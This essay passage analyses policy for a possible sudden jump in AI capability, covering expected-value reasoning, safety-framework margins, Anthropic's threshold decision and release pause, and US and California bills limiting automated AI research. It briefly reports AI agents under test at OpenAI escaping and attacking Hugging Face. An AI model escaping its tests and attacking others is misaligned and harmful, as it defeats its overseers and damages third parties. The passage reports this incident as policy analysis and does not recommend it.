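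A measure that works against one mechanism can be useless against another. Slowing the leading companies would slow a feedback loop inside them, but it could give a small laboratory with a new method more time to overtake them. Restricting chip sales helps against a hardware overhang only if it begins years in advance, because the overhang consists of chips already installed.

Someone can also favour a targeted measure without expecting the event it targets. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Anthropic's figures on automated research do not suggest that an intelligence explosion is close. He expects people to keep doing the parts of the work that are hard to specify, even if AI performs every well-defined task, and he does not expect this to produce a discontinuity. But he regards this human bottleneck as essential for staying in control, and a fully closed loop could remove it.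 He therefore considers the closed loop a more important and practical target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power or harm.

### A decision with invented numbers

Preparing for a jump is worth the cost when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a jump, *L* is the loss that preparation would avoid if the jump came, and *C* is the cost of preparing. Nothing in this formula refers to a mechanism.

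Suppose a jump has a 5% chance of happening and is equally likely to come from self-improvement or from a new method found outside the leading companies. A government can choose among four plans. The numbers are invented, and the amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Cost | Loss avoided if self-improvement | Loss avoided if new method | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preparation | 10 | 350 | 350 | 7.5 |
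| Limits inside leading companies | 10 | 500 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defences against a method found elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Both targeted plans | 20 | 500 | 500 | 5.0 |

General preparation avoids an expected loss of 5% of $350 billion, or $17.5 billion, and costs $10 billion, for an expected gain of $7.5 billion. It is the best choice for a government that doesn't know which mechanism to expect. If the government could learn the mechanism in advance, it would buy only the matching plan, and its expected gain would rise to $15 billion, which is 5% of $500 billion less the $10 billion cost. Knowing the mechanism is therefore worth up to $7.5 billion, three-quarters of the cost of the preparation.

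The government doesn't need to be certain of the mechanism, because limits inside the leading companies become better than general preparation once it is more than 70% sure that a jump would come from self-improvement. A study that identified the right mechanism four times out of five would raise the expected gain to 10 billion, so it would be worth 2.5 billion.

The value of knowing the mechanism also depends on how likely a jump is. At 1%, no plan is worth its cost, even for a government that knows the mechanism. Between 2% and about 2.9%, only the plan that matches the mechanism is worth buying, so a government has reason to prepare only if it knows which plan that is. Above about 6.7%, a government that doesn't know the mechanism does best to buy both targeted plans, and knowing it would save only the 10 billion spent on the wrong one. Someone who thinks a jump is quite likely therefore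 has less reason to wait for a better theory of its cause.

The example favors the targeted plans by assuming that only two mechanisms are possible. Both plans would fail against a third mechanism that nobody had thought of, while general preparation might still work.

### Safety margins in company frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. The companies usually try to set a warning threshold below the dangerous level so that they have time to respond. Whether the margin is wide enough depends on how much a model can improve between tests.

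Setting a warning level some margin below the dangerous level depends on continuous progress at a roughly known rate. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and sets the warning at a third of the dangerous level. If the ability grows as fast as METR's time horizon does now, it rises about 1.8-fold between tests, so a model just below the warning at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. If the pace doubled, the ability would rise 3.2-fold and could pass both levels between tests. More frequent testing would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if a new method raised the ability fivefold in a single model. The margin also doesn't allow for abilities that a test fails to bring out. For example, changing two settings tripled an OpenAI model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

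Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and brought three new versions into effect between late April and early July 2026. The policy's warning threshold for AI research is meant to detect self-improvement, so it applies when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. If a new method doubled the pace without AI's help, the threshold would not apply, although safety staff would have just as little time to respond.

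The company has now decided that it has met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. Acting on a forecast is sensible when waiting for proof would leave no time to spare. But if the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, as METR thinks possible, the company recognised it almost four months late, which is longer than the time horizon now takes to double.

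On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause protects the public from a dangerous ability in a finished model, but by itself it does not slow a loop that runs on unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledged in its October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may need an additional element to address the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

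### The US proposals of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model (press release, Targeted News Service, 3 December). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

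Approval before release hardly depends on how a model became capable, so it could catch an ability that appeared abruptly or came from a new method, if the tests revealed it. But it comes too late if the danger begins earlier. A self-improvement loop could run for many rounds inside a company before anyone asked for approval, and the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. Approval also can't stop people from copying a published method that runs on ordinary chips.

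The SAFE AI Act covers more of these cases, because evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally. These tests might still not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since the agents escaped during a test. The act's most unusual provision would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities, or on the resources used to develop them. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

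These powers suit self-improvement best, because a company approaching its limit can run fewer rounds or wait longer between them. With a new method, the company may discover only after training that it has exceeded the limit, and a cap on computing power would not stop a method that needs much less of it. The regulator would also have to choose a measure of capability, and a rapid rise on a single benchmark could trigger the limit even if broader ability had barely improved.

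Timing is a more immediate weakness. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At its present pace, the time horizon would double five times in that period, from about one week of work to more than seven months. The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but only for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Such an order works whatever the mechanism, provided someone notices the danger in time and knows which company to stop.

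SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December, targets the loop much more precisely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to advanced AI research and development. The other would require a company to wait a set period after last changing a model before using it to automate such research. If the wait were three months, no new model could start contributing to its successor sooner than that, though each round could still bring a large gain. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

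SB 27 applies only to developers that have spent more than a billion dollars on advanced AI research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. It would therefore not cover a small company that found a much better method. That limit seems reasonable if self-improvement is the most likely cause of a jump, but it means the bill would not protect against every kind of jump.

### When the jump does not come

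If a jump has a 5% chance of happening, then 19 times out of 20 a government that prepares for one will have prepared for something that doesn't happen. Preparing can still be the right decision, as insuring a house is for most people. But preparation can do harm as well as waste money.

In 1976 American health officials feared that a new strain of swine flu would cause a pandemic like the one in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The episode also made the public less trusting of later warnings.

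Slowing AI down has a drawback of this kind, because it delays useful applications. Amodei joined the field hoping to speed up medical research. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better treatments and that a slowdown delayed this by one year. The slowdown would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that killed 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as the delay lost. Many people who worry about AI would say a slowdown reduces the risk by far more than that, but someone who considers a jump very unlikely could reasonably disagree.

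If only 23% of alarms about a doubled pace of progress are genuine, as in the earlier example, a policy of pausing after every alarm would also cause more than three unnecessary pauses for each necessary one. Companies and voters would probably stop supporting the policy.

General preparation wastes the least, since good security and incident reporting are useful even if progress stays smooth. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. The swine flu programme offers a lesson for more burdensome measures. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating the decision to make the vaccine and the decision to use it as one. Officials could have produced the doses, stored them and waited to see whether the virus spread. The SAFE AI Act would allow something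 similar, because it gives the regulator a power to limit growth without fixing a limit in advance. Inspectors could be in place and measurements agreed before any limit was imposed. But with progress this fast, there might be only a few weeks between a clear warning and the need to act.
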